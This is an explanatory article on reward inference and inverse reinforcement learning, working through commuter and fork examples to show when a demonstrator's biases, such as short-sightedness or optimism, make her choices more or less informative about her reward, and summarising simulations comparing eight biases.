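# When human irrationality helps or hurts reward inference

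## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. The person, who is simulated in much of the research, is called the demonstrator, and the machine that does the estimating is called the learner. When the evidence is demonstrations, meaning records of someone carrying out a task, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function.

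Engineers took up the inverse problem because a reward function that reliably produces the intended behaviour is hard to write by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions the study of animal behaviour as another use. Developers of large language models rely on a closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of answers and a training procedure fits a reward model to their choices. A machine could instead copy the demonstrator, but *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the usual reason for preferring the reward, which is that a learner that has it can compute new behaviour to suit a changed environment.

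Every method for inferring a reward from behaviour needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. People misjudge probabilities, favour the near future over the distant future and make mistakes, so the assumption is never quite true.

### From wants to actions

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

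A commuter at a station can take a direct bus, which gets her home at an intermediate time, or take a train to an interchange and try to catch a connection. The bus outcome is worth 7 to her. If she takes the train, with probability 0.8 she catches the connection and gets home early, which is worth θ, and with probability 0.2 she misses it and gets home late, which is worth 2. The learner is given the timetable and the other rewards, and has to infer the reward parameter θ. In larger problems, θ is a list of numbers.

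To find the best action, a planner works backwards with the Bellman optimality update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The value V of s is the highest Q-value among the available actions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and θ is 10. The value of the interchange is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. At the station, one step earlier, the train has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56 and the bus has a Q-value of 7, so the train is the best choice.

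A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A planner maps a reward parameter to the policy that the demonstrator follows, so people with the same reward parameter but different planners can make different journeys. A commuter with the same θ of 10 boards the bus if she discounts at 0.8, because she then values the train at 6.72. She also boards the bus if she discounts correctly but puts her chance of catching the connection at 0.6, because she then values the train at 6.12.

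*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the main study of how biases affect reward inference, defines irrationality in terms of the planner. A rational planner returns a policy with the highest achievable expected value for every θ, and a demonstrator is irrational if their planner falls short of that value for at least one θ. The commuter who discounts at 0.8 therefore counts as irrational, even though she travels exactly as an optimal commuter would unless θ lies between about 9.2 and 10.4. The definition also treats the discount of 0.9 as a fact about the task, so her lower discount counts as an error, although a critic could fairly call it a preference.

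### Bayes' rule and the bias model

A learner that reasons in probabilities begins with a prior, P(θ), over the candidate reward parameters, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if θ were true. To compute it, the learner runs each candidate θ through a planner and multiplies the probabilities that the resulting policy gives to the observed actions. This planner is the learner's bias model. A theory of human error, right or wrong, affects the inference only through the likelihood.

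Suppose the bias model is perfect rationality, and the candidates for the commuter are θ = 8 and θ = 12. An optimal commuter boards the train only if θ exceeds about 9.2, so a single train ride reduces the probability of θ = 8 to zero. If θ is 8 and she once boarded the train absent-mindedly, no later evidence could raise that probability again.

Boltzmann rationality softens the rule by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), so better actions are exponentially more likely and every action remains possible. The rationality constant β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimality. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two Q-values. For a gap of 2, this probability is 0.55 when β is 0.1,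 0.88 when β is 1, and very nearly 1 when β is 10. Ramachandran and Amir computed the Q-values as if all later choices would be optimal. Chan and colleagues also softened the Bellman update, replacing the maximum with a weighted average.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the two candidate values of θ are equally likely at the start. If θ is 12, the train is worth 9 against 7 for the bus, and the commuter boards it with probability 0.88. If θ is 8, the train is worth 6.12, and she boards it with probability 0.29. When the learner sees her board the train, the probability of θ = 12 rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.29), which is 0.75. If she had taken the bus, it would have fallen to 0.14.

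Suppose only the bias model changes, and the learner now assumes she discounts at 0.7. If θ is 12, the train is worth exactly 7 to her, so she is equally likely to take the train or the bus. If θ is 8, the train is worth 4.76. After a bus ride, the probability that θ = 12 is now 0.36 instead of 0.14, because a short-sighted commuter might well take the bus even if she badly wanted an early evening. After a train ride, it is 0.84 instead of 0.75.

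### How Boltzmann rationality became the default

The earliest work assumed that demonstrators were optimal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount how the field soon dropped that assumption, as several groups with different motives converged on the exponential formula. One of these groups, Ramachandran and Amir, claimed as one advantage that the learner no longer had to treat the expert as infallible.

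*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the formula also applies to far more than demonstrations. A person who answers a comparison chooses between two trajectories, and a person who switches a robot off chooses between stopping it and letting it carry on. Corrections and spoken instructions fit the same pattern. In each case the learner needs to know which options the person had and how each option translates into robot behaviour. The same likelihood then applies to all of them, which is useful for combining several kinds of evidence.

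There are also theoretical arguments for the formula. Jeon and colleagues derived it as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average. This distribution assumes nothing about the person's errors beyond that average shortfall, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. Another derivation, which *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Ortega and Braun, starts from an agent who is initially indifferent between actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges these advantages but points out that there are alternatives. Random-utility models, which marketing researchers use widely, add a random disturbance to the utility of each option and assume the person picks the option with the highest result.

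None of this is evidence that people err in the way the Boltzmann model describes. The maximum-entropy argument is strongest when the learner knows only how much reward a person's mistakes lose on average, and psychologists know much more than that. Researchers seem to have adopted the model largely for convenience. Ghosal and colleagues and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) both observe that many authors leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes a Boltzmann model with a fixed β as the standard one for learning from human preferences.

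### Bias and noise

Horter and colleagues argue that a fixed β treats every departure from reward-maximising behaviour as uniform random noise. If a commuter prefers the train but sometimes takes the bus at random, an observer can infer her preference over many evenings from how often she takes each. A systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction each time, so more observations do not average it out.

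More data can make a learner more confident in the wrong reward if the learner misjudges how steeply the person discounts. Suppose θ is 12 and the commuter discounts so steeply that she takes the bus every evening. After five bus rides, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise around a discount of 0.9 will give the true value a probability of less than 1 in 7,000.

Some biases are also easy to tell apart from Boltzmann noise. Given two options, a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses the better one with probability at least one half, whatever the value of β, but people sometimes favour the worse one. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem, in which subjects read a description of a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be the more probable,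 and no value of β reproduces that majority. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the Boltzmann formula cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, a learner that relies on it cannot recover the right reward when it is unknown.

Both kinds of demonstrator are irrational under Chan and colleagues' definition, because a Boltzmann policy with a finite β is also suboptimal.

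### What the evidence can settle

Even with the right bias model, behaviour may not determine the reward. Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward and, if not, what ambiguity would remain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by grouping together all reward functions that would produce the same data. With unlimited data, the learner can identify the right group but not the right reward function within it.

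The standard example of such an ambiguity is potential shaping. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Once discounted, the additions along any path cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whichever path the demonstrator takes. Every option therefore shifts equally, and optimal behaviour doesn't change; Skalse and colleagues credit the proof to Ng and others in 1999. If Φ is 3 at the interchange and 0 elsewhere, the commuter receives a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for reaching the interchange and loses 3 on leaving it, which is also 2.7 when discounted back to the station. The train is still worth 7.56 when θ is 10. However many evenings the learner observes, it cannot tell whether she has this reward or the original one. But the cancellation depends on the discount.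 For a commuter who discounts at 0.7, the bonus is still 2.7 but the later loss counts for only 2.1, so the two rewards can lead to different choices.

Whether such ambiguity matters depends on how the learner uses the inferred reward. If several rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment, any of them will do for finding an optimal policy there. In a different environment, their optimal policies may differ.

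Because real data is finite, we also need a measure of partial success. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true θ, and lower is better. With two equally likely candidates, it is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) before the learner observes any behaviour. A train ride that raises the probability of the true θ to 0.75 lowers the log loss to 0.29, while a misleading bus ride that lowers that probability to 0.14 raises the log loss to 1.94. Chan and colleagues average the log loss over true parameters and over the behaviour that each produces. When the bias model is correct, the average decrease from the starting log loss equals the mutual information between behaviour and reward.

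### Two questions about an irrational demonstrator

Research on human planning made it more urgent to get the bias model right. Psychologists and behavioural economists had documented many departures from optimal choice, including hyperbolic discounting (steep impatience about the near future and mild impatience about the far), loss aversion, and the illusion of control over chance events. Meanwhile, cognitive scientists were modelling how one person infers another's goals from their actions, and Ghosal and colleagues count a 2007 paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe among those that arrived at the Boltzmann formula. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman brought hyperbolic discounting into reward inference in 2016. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write down a complete bias model, since doing so would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science.

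Chan and colleagues separate two questions. The first is how much a demonstrator's behaviour can reveal to a learner that models her correctly. An optimal demonstrator sometimes reveals the most, but an irrational one can reveal more. If the candidate values of θ are 8 and 12, one journey by an optimal commuter is enough to identify θ. If they are 10 and 12, she takes the train in either case and reveals nothing. A commuter who discounts at 0.8, and otherwise chooses without error, takes the bus if θ is 10 and the train if it is 12, so a learner that models her discount correctly can infer θ from a single journey.

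Comparing a learner that knows the commuter's discount with one that always assumes 0.9 shows what happens when the learner's bias model is wrong. The candidates are again 8 and 12, and choices are again Boltzmann with β = 1. The average log loss after one journey is as follows.

| Commuter's actual discount | Learner knows the discount | Learner assumes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
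| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Here short-sightedness makes the commuter less informative even to a learner that knows about it, though watching one journey still improves slightly on the starting level of 0.69. The learner that assumes the wrong discount gains almost nothing from watching a commuter who discounts at 0.7, and it ends up worse informed than before if she discounts at 0.5.

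## Why a biased choice can reveal more than an optimal one

Short-sightedness made the commuter's choice less informative when the candidate values of the reward θ were 8 and 12, because it raised the value at which she switches from the bus to the train. The optimal switching point, about 9.2, lies between the two candidates. It rises to 12 if she discounts at 0.7 and to 17 if she discounts at 0.5. With a switching point of 17, she will usually take the bus whether θ is 8 or 12.

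The effect reversed when the candidate values of θ were 10 and 12. An optimal commuter takes the train at either value, but a mild, known bias makes her choice depend on θ.

### Many rewards, one best action

An optimal choice shows that an option is at least as good as the alternatives, but it doesn't show by how much. Skalse and colleagues give the exact extent of this ambiguity. Suppose the learner knows every optimal action in every state under the true reward R₁. Another reward R₂ fits that evidence if and only if some function Ψ over states satisfies

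E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ serves as the value function under R₂. The inequality puts no limit on how bad a rejected action may be. If the train is worth 7.56 to the commuter and she always takes it, the bus could be worth 7 to her, or 1, or −100.

Actual demonstrations reveal less than this, because an optimal person visits only some of the states. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward can vary even more widely in the states she avoids.

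*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists several reasons why one optimal policy fits many rewards. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward leaves the best actions unchanged. Two quite different rewards may also share an optimal policy in a particular environment. Short-sighted choices can distinguish between rewards that share an optimal policy in this last way. They cannot rule out the constant reward or reveal the scale, since a short-sighted person who otherwise chooses without error would act the same way if all her rewards doubled.

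### A near goal and a far goal

Suppose a person at a fork chooses once, without error, between two goals. The near goal is one step away and worth θ, which is 0, 1 or 4 with equal probability. The far goal is five steps away in the other direction and worth 10. The learner knows everything about the situation except θ.

With a discount of 0.99, the far goal is worth 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51 at the fork, and the near goal is worth at most 4 × 0.99 = 3.96. She chooses the far goal whatever θ is, so the learner's probabilities stay at one third each and its log loss stays at ln 3 ≈ 1.10, however many times it observes her choice.

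With a discount of 0.5, the far goal is worth 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31. The near goal is worth 0, 0.5 or 2, depending on θ, so she goes far if θ is 0 and near if θ is 1 or 4. Suppose the learner is given her discount. If she goes far, it assigns probability 1 to θ = 0, and its log loss is zero. If she goes near, it assigns probability one half to each of 1 and 4, and its log loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The average log loss over the three equally likely values of θ is (0 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.46.

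The demonstrator loses reward by making the choice that provides this information. Judged by the discount of 0.99, when θ is 1 she gives up 9.51 and receives 0.99. The learner also needs to know her discount to benefit, since it would misread the same choice if it had the wrong model of her bias.

### Measuring what behaviour can reveal

Entropy measures the learner's uncertainty before it observes anything:

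H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log P(θ)

For three equally likely rewards this is ln 3. The conditional entropy H(θ | policy) is the uncertainty that remains once the learner knows the policy, averaged over the policies it might see. Mutual information is the difference:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

At the fork, mutual information is zero for the person who discounts at 0.99, and 1.10 − 0.46 = 0.64 for the person who discounts at 0.5. (These figures use natural logarithms; base-2 logarithms would give the same quantities in bits.)

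Mutual information limits what any inference method can achieve, however clever. Suppose a method sees a policy π and assigns each reward the probability q(θ | π), while Bayes' rule with the correct planner would assign p(θ | π). The method's average log loss is

H(θ | policy) + average of Σ p(θ | π) log [ p(θ | π) / q(θ | π) ]

The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is never negative. The average log loss therefore cannot fall below H(θ | policy), and no method can improve on the prior by more than the mutual information. Suppose a learner sees the short-sighted person go near and puts probability 0.9 on θ = 4 and 0.1 on θ = 1. Its log loss is 0.11 when θ is 4 but 2.30 when θ is 1, and the average of 1.20 is well above the 0.69 it would get from an even split.

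The same limit applies to a learner that sees only a few journeys. The journeys depend on θ only through the policy, so they cannot contain more information about θ than the policy does. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for unlimited data, showing that any ambiguity in the data remains in everything a learner could compute from it.

For a planner that never randomises, there is also a limit that depends on the size of the problem. Once θ is fixed, so is the policy, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the policy. With |A| actions available in each of |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. The entropy of a quantity with N possible values is at most log N, so the policy can carry at most |S| log|A|. It also cannot carry more than the learner's initial uncertainty, which is at most log|Θ| when there are |Θ| candidate rewards. Chan and colleagues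 put the two limits together:

I(θ; policy) ≤ min( log|Θ|, |S| log|A| )

At the fork, only one state offers a choice, and that choice is between two actions, so the bound is the smaller of ln 3 and ln 2, which is 0.69. The short-sighted person's 0.64 is the most any deterministic planner could reach, because one two-way choice cannot split three equally likely rewards evenly.

In larger environments, an optimal planner may hinder reward inference by returning the same policy for every plausible reward. The number of possible policies is seldom the obstacle. For example, a grid of 25 cells with four moves in each has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies.

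### A planner that works as a code

Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between an optimal and an irrational demonstrator can be as wide as this bound permits. In their construction, one action, a*, gives a reward of θ in every state, and every other action gives no reward. θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to the number of deterministic policies. Because θ is always positive, an optimal demonstrator takes a* in every state regardless of θ's value, and the mutual information is zero.

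To build the irrational planner, Chan and colleagues number all the deterministic policies in some fixed order. A person whose reward parameter is θ follows policy number θ. Each reward has its own policy, so a learner that knows the numbering can recover θ exactly, and the mutual information is log|Θ|.

With two states and two actions, a* and b, there are four policies. We can number them 1 to 4: a* in both states, a* in the first and b in the second, b in the first and a* in the second, and b in both. A person whose θ is 4 would gain the most from a*, yet she takes b in both states and earns nothing.

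This planner is a code that translates rewards into policies, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it artificial and contrived. It has nothing to do with impatience, fear of loss or any other documented human tendency. The proof does rule out a general theorem that optimal behaviour is always at least as informative as irrational behaviour. It also shows that the shortfall has no upper limit as the number of candidate rewards grows. But it gives no reason to expect that a person with an ordinary bias will be informative. (They prove a similar gap for Boltzmann demonstrators, whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise.)

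The construction also favours the irrational planner because the optimal person reveals everything except the size of the reward for a*. That number is of little use to a machine that has already identified a* as best, unless the machine has to weigh the reward against something else.

A more natural example is a person who is still learning how a task works. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a choice between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. In the extreme case, each action produces either fruit half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. A newcomer who is learning the odds from experience will tend to repeat an action that has just produced her favourite fruit and switch if it produced the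 other. Her first choice reveals nothing, but an observer who sees which fruit it produced can learn something about her taste from her second.

Giles and Chan also simulated a four-state environment with four candidate rewards related by potential shaping. A Boltzmann demonstrator who already knew the task behaved identically under all four, so 500 trajectories revealed nothing about which reward was true. When the demonstrator was instead a newcomer learning from the rewards she received, with β set to 5, the learner inferring the reward assigned the true one a probability approaching 1. In a gridworld with 25 candidate rewards, however, the newcomer could reveal more when β was 2, but the experienced demonstrator revealed more when β was 10. The learner in these comparisons knew exactly how the newcomer updated her estimates, which an observer of real novices would have to guess.

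### Why not copy a rational person?

If a person already acts optimally, a machine could copy her and ignore θ. At the fork, it would go far and be right every time. This objection is sound as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the data is used only to compute an optimal policy for that same environment.

The objection fails when the environment changes. Chan and colleagues describe a case with two states, a prize state and an empty state, and two actions, A and B. Arriving in the prize state gives a reward of θ, a whole number of at least 1, after either action. Arriving in the empty state gives a reward of 0 after A and −1 after B. At first, A always leads to the prize state and B always leads to the empty state. An optimal person takes A whatever θ is, so a learner can copy her perfectly without discovering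 anything about θ.

Now suppose the dynamics change, so that A always leads to the empty state and pays nothing. B leads to the prize state with probability 2/(2i + 1), where i is a whole number that picks out one of many possible new environments, and otherwise leads to the empty state. The expected reward from B is

[ 2θ − (2i − 1) ] / (2i + 1)

B's expected reward is positive if θ is at least i, and negative otherwise. Neither the payoffs nor the new probabilities depend on the current state, so expected future reward is the same wherever the person lands, and the best action is the one with the higher immediate expected reward. If i is 3, for example, B reaches the prize state with probability 2/7, and its expected reward is 1/7 when θ is 3 and −1/7 when θ is 2, compared with zero for A. A machine that must choose the best action for every value of i therefore needs to know θ exactly.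 The optimal person's behaviour in the original environment provides none of that information, but in this proof a Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour does.

Even partial knowledge of θ can matter at the fork. Suppose a robot will face the same choice after a change that leaves the far goal reachable only one time in five. With a discount of 0.99, going far is now worth 1.90 on average, and going near is worth 0.99 × θ. A robot that copied the optimal person would go far and get 1.90. A robot that had learned from the person who discounts at 0.5 would go near whenever she did, because θ is then either 1 or 4, and their average gives going near the higher expected value. Averaged over the three rewards, this robot would get 2.28.

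If the person had discounted at 0.7, she would have gone near only when θ was 4. The learner's average log loss would again have been 0.46, but the robot would have got 2.59, the same as if it had known θ. Log loss treats every distinction between rewards alike, including those that don't affect the next decision.

Estimating a reward doesn't guarantee success in a new environment either. Suppose the learner does not know how much the commuter values any of her arrival times after the interchange. It cannot distinguish a commuter who values getting home early at 10 and late at 2 from one who values both at 8.4, because with an 80 per cent chance of catching the connection, the interchange is worth 8.4 to both. If the connection began to fail half the time, the first commuter should switch to the bus, while the second should stay on the train.

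Skalse and colleagues prove a strong general version of this. When rewards can depend on the next state, the training data may leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics differ from those in training. This holds for any data a learner could compute from Q-values, including optimal and Boltzmann behaviour. A mistaken belief about the environment can make different rewards lead to different choices. If both commuters wrongly believed they had a 60 per cent chance of catching the connection, the one with values of 10 and 2 would take the bus today and the other would take the train. A learner that knew about the mistake could then tell them apart.

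### Where the boundary falls

At the fork, a person who chooses without error chooses the near goal when γθ exceeds 10γ⁵, or equivalently when θ exceeds 10γ⁴. Her behaviour changes only at this boundary, where she is indifferent between the goals. A bias in her discount moves the boundary.

| Discount | Boundary | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.61 | far | far | far | 1.10 |
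| 0.8 | 4.10 | far | far | far | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 2.40 | far | far | near | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | far | near | near | 0.46 |

A person who discounts at 0.8 is clearly short-sighted by the standard of 0.99, but her boundary still lies above all three candidates, so the learner gains nothing. For a choice of this kind, mutual information depends only on the probability p, before any observation, that θ lies above the boundary:

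I(θ; policy) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is one half. A bias therefore helps only if the plausible rewards lie on both sides of the new boundary. For a biased choice to reveal more than an optimal one, the new boundary must also divide the probability more evenly than the optimal boundary does.

An optimal choice can easily reveal more than a biased one. If the candidates for θ were 8, 9 and 12, the optimal person would go near only for 12, and the average log loss would fall to 0.46. The person who discounts at 0.5 would go near every time, so her choice would reveal nothing about θ. Her bias is the same as before and only the rewards that the learner considers plausible have changed, so whether a bias is informative depends on the task.

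Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) find a similar condition for demonstrators with different levels of skill in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. Adding a less skilled demonstrator to an optimal one can narrow the set of possible rewards, but only if the less skilled one sometimes takes actions the optimal one never takes.

Two people whose choices switch at different values of θ can reveal more about it than one person can. If two people at the fork have the same θ, but one discounts at 0.5 and the other at 0.7, both go far when θ is 0, they split when it is 1, and both go near when it is 4, so their choices together identify θ exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves more broadly that, for demonstrators whose choices are partly random, knowing the optimal policy under two different discount rates, or under two sufficiently different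 sets of dynamics, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the policies, which no finite set of demonstrations can supply.

People can also reveal more about the reward when they are deliberately teaching than when they are performing efficiently. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to show a partner which coloured tiles on a grid were safe. These participants took roundabout routes over the safe colours, and a standard algorithm recovered the reward more accurately from their routes than from ordinary play. A short-sighted person isn't choosing her actions to inform an observer, so any information she gives is accidental.

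A learner that controls the environment can move the boundary without relying on anyone's bias. If the far goal at the fork were worth 2 instead of 10, the optimal person's boundary would fall from 9.61 to 1.92. She would then go near only when θ was 4, which reveals as much as the choice of someone who discounts at 0.7 in the original environment, and she would lose no reward by doing so. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposes algorithms that choose environments for this purpose, and notes that even unlimited demonstrations from one fixed environment may fail to produce a suitable reward. A learner that can only watch people in their ordinary surroundings cannot change the environment, so a known bias may be the only thing that makes their choices differ.

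## Eight biases compared in simulation

Short-sightedness helps at the fork because of the particular rewards and distances there. Chan and colleagues compared eight common biases in small random worlds to see whether they also help in environments that weren't designed to favor them.

They used simulated demonstrators because an experimenter cannot give a person a chosen bias at a chosen strength, and cannot look up the person's true reward to check the learner's estimate. Giles and Chan gave the same reason for starting with simulations in their study of newcomers. In *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan (2026) describes psychologists' partial solution, which is to find or create situations where they can treat either the bias or the preference as known. For instance, they might assume that student participants want to win as much money as possible.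 That gives them a reward to check estimates against, but they still cannot set the participants' biases.

An earlier simulation had shown that other errors can easily outweigh the effect of a bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a learner to infer the demonstrator's planner. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than a wrong assumption about the bias. But the learner had to replace exact planning with a trainable approximation, which lost far more accuracy than inferring the planner gained. Chan and colleagues avoided both sources of error by giving the learner the demonstrator's true planner and computing every probability exactly. Their results therefore measure the most a learner could gain from each bias.

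### The altered updates

A planner can find the value of every state by setting all the values to zero and applying the Bellman optimality update repeatedly until they settle. Chan and colleagues stopped when the largest change fell below 0.001. To make a biased planner, they altered one part of the update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Boltzmann noise models a general tendency to make mistakes. It replaces the maximum Q-value with an average of the Q-values, weighted in proportion to exp(βQ).

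Two of the biases change the transition probabilities. The first is the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. The planner raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

Pₙ(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ

The commuter's true chance of catching her connection is 0.8. If n is 2, she believes it is 0.94, and as n grows she comes to treat the most likely outcome as certain. If n is below 1, she underestimates her control. At n = 0.1, she believes the chance is only 0.53.

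The other distortion of probability is optimism or pessimism, which depends on how good each outcome would be:

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp( ω[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] )

A positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier than they are, and a negative ω makes bad ones seem likelier. If getting home early is worth 10 to the commuter, an ω of 0.1 raises her estimate of catching the connection from 0.8 to 0.90, and an ω of −0.1 lowers it to 0.64. An optimist's estimate also rises with θ, whereas the illusion of control distorts the odds by the same amount however much the commuter stands to gain.

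The prospect bias changes the reward. It borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. The planner replaces a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative reward r with −c log(1 + |r|). A larger c means stronger aversion to losses. The logarithm also shrinks large amounts relative to small ones.

For the peak bias, which Chan and colleagues call extremal, the planner changes how it combines the present reward with the future. People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. In place of r + γV(s′), the planner uses

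max[ r(s, a, s′), (1 − α) r(s, a, s′) + αV(s′) ]

When α is 1, the demonstrator maximises the highest reward she expects to get along the way. She would rather have nothing followed by 5 than two rewards of 4, although the 4s add up to more. When α is 0, she cares only about the next reward.

The last three biases are forms of impatience. One planner simply uses a lower discount factor γ. Another applies the update only h times, so that rewards more than h steps away have no effect on the choice. The third represents hyperbolic discounting, with a formula that Chan and colleagues took from Alexander and Brown's 2010 work on learning in the brain. It divides the usual sum by a term that grows with the value of the next state:

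[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] / [ 1 + kV(s′) ]

This is hyperbolic because, if γ is 1 and the only reward on a path is v at its end, the value is v / (1 + kv) one step before the reward, v / (1 + 2kv) two steps before, and v / (1 + tkv) t steps before. The value therefore falls quickly at first and slowly later. In the usual hyperbolic formula, v / (1 + kt), the rate of decline does not depend on the size of the reward, but here a larger reward loses value faster, and no reward can be worth more than 1 / (tk) from t steps away.

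The table shows how these changes affect the commuter, whose task has a discount of 0.9.

| Planner | Part altered | Setting | She takes the train if θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | none | – | 9.2 |
| Boltzmann noise | maximum | β = 1 | 9.2, but only more often than not |
| Illusion of control | probabilities | n = 2 | 8.1 |
| Illusion of control | probabilities | n = 0.1 | 12.8 |
| Optimism | probabilities | ω = 0.1 | 8.5 |
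| Pessimism | probabilities | ω = −0.1 | 11.5 |
| Prospect | reward | any c | 12.6 |
| Peak reward only | sum of present and future | α = 1 | 8.3 |
| Lower discount | discount | γ = 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Limited planning | number of updates | h = 1 | no value |
| Hyperbolic discounting | discount | k = 0.01 | 10.0 |

Six of the eight planners have a setting at which the bias disappears, or nearly so: a very large β, n = 1, ω = 0, the task's own discount, a large h, or k = 0. The prospect and peak planners have no such setting. The parameter c has no effect on the commuter, because she faces no losses, but the logarithm still makes her undervalue an early evening.

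### Twenty random worlds

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions, and set the true discount at 0.99. They considered 64 possible reward vectors. For each planner and strength of bias, they simulated demonstrators pursuing these rewards and gave the learner a trajectory of 3, 15 or 30 steps. They also gave the learner the correct planner, and it applied Bayes' rule to all 64 reward vectors.

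If the 64 rewards are equally likely at the start, the log loss begins at ln 64, or 4.16. Ten states with two actions allow 1,024 deterministic policies, so a planner could give every reward its own policy. The length of the trajectory is a tighter limit. Each step shows the learner one choice between two actions, which gives at most ln 2 of information, so three steps can reduce the average log loss by at most 2.08, half its starting value, whatever the bias.

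For seven of the eight biases, the learner reached a lower log loss in at least one setting than it did with the rational demonstrator. The prospect bias led to a higher loss at every value of c that Chan and colleagues tried. With 30 steps of data, the most informative demonstrators were the optimist with ω = 3.16, the illusion-of-control planner with n = 0.1 and the Boltzmann planner with β = 10. Their advantage over the rational demonstrator grew as the trajectories got longer.

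That growth makes sense because, in a world of ten states, at least 20 of the 30 steps must start from a state the demonstrator has already visited. A rational demonstrator with a single best action in each state will repeat her earlier choice there, and the learner gains nothing from seeing it again. A Boltzmann demonstrator may choose differently on each visit, and how often she picks each action gradually shows how far apart the actions' values are. An optimist doesn't vary her choices this way, but her policy can differ between rewards that have the same optimal policy, and a longer trajectory is more likely to reach a state where the difference shows.

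The winning settings don't look much like the human tendencies they are named after. At ω = 3.16, a person facing two equally likely outcomes, one better by a single unit of value, believes the better one has a 96 per cent chance of happening. The value of ω also depends on the units of reward. If every reward had been twice as large, an ω of 1.58 would have produced the same behaviour, so we can't use 3.16 to judge how optimistic a person would be if their behaviour were informative.

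The illusion-of-control result is stranger, because an n of 0.1 represents the opposite of an illusion of control. This demonstrator treats odds of 90 to 10 as roughly 55 to 45, so she thinks her actions make very little difference to what happens next. Yet she always picks the better action, however small the difference between the two. A real person who felt so helpless would probably choose carelessly or not at all. The experiment shows that flattened probabilities can help tell rewards apart, but it doesn't support the idea that the overconfidence psychologists have documented does so best.

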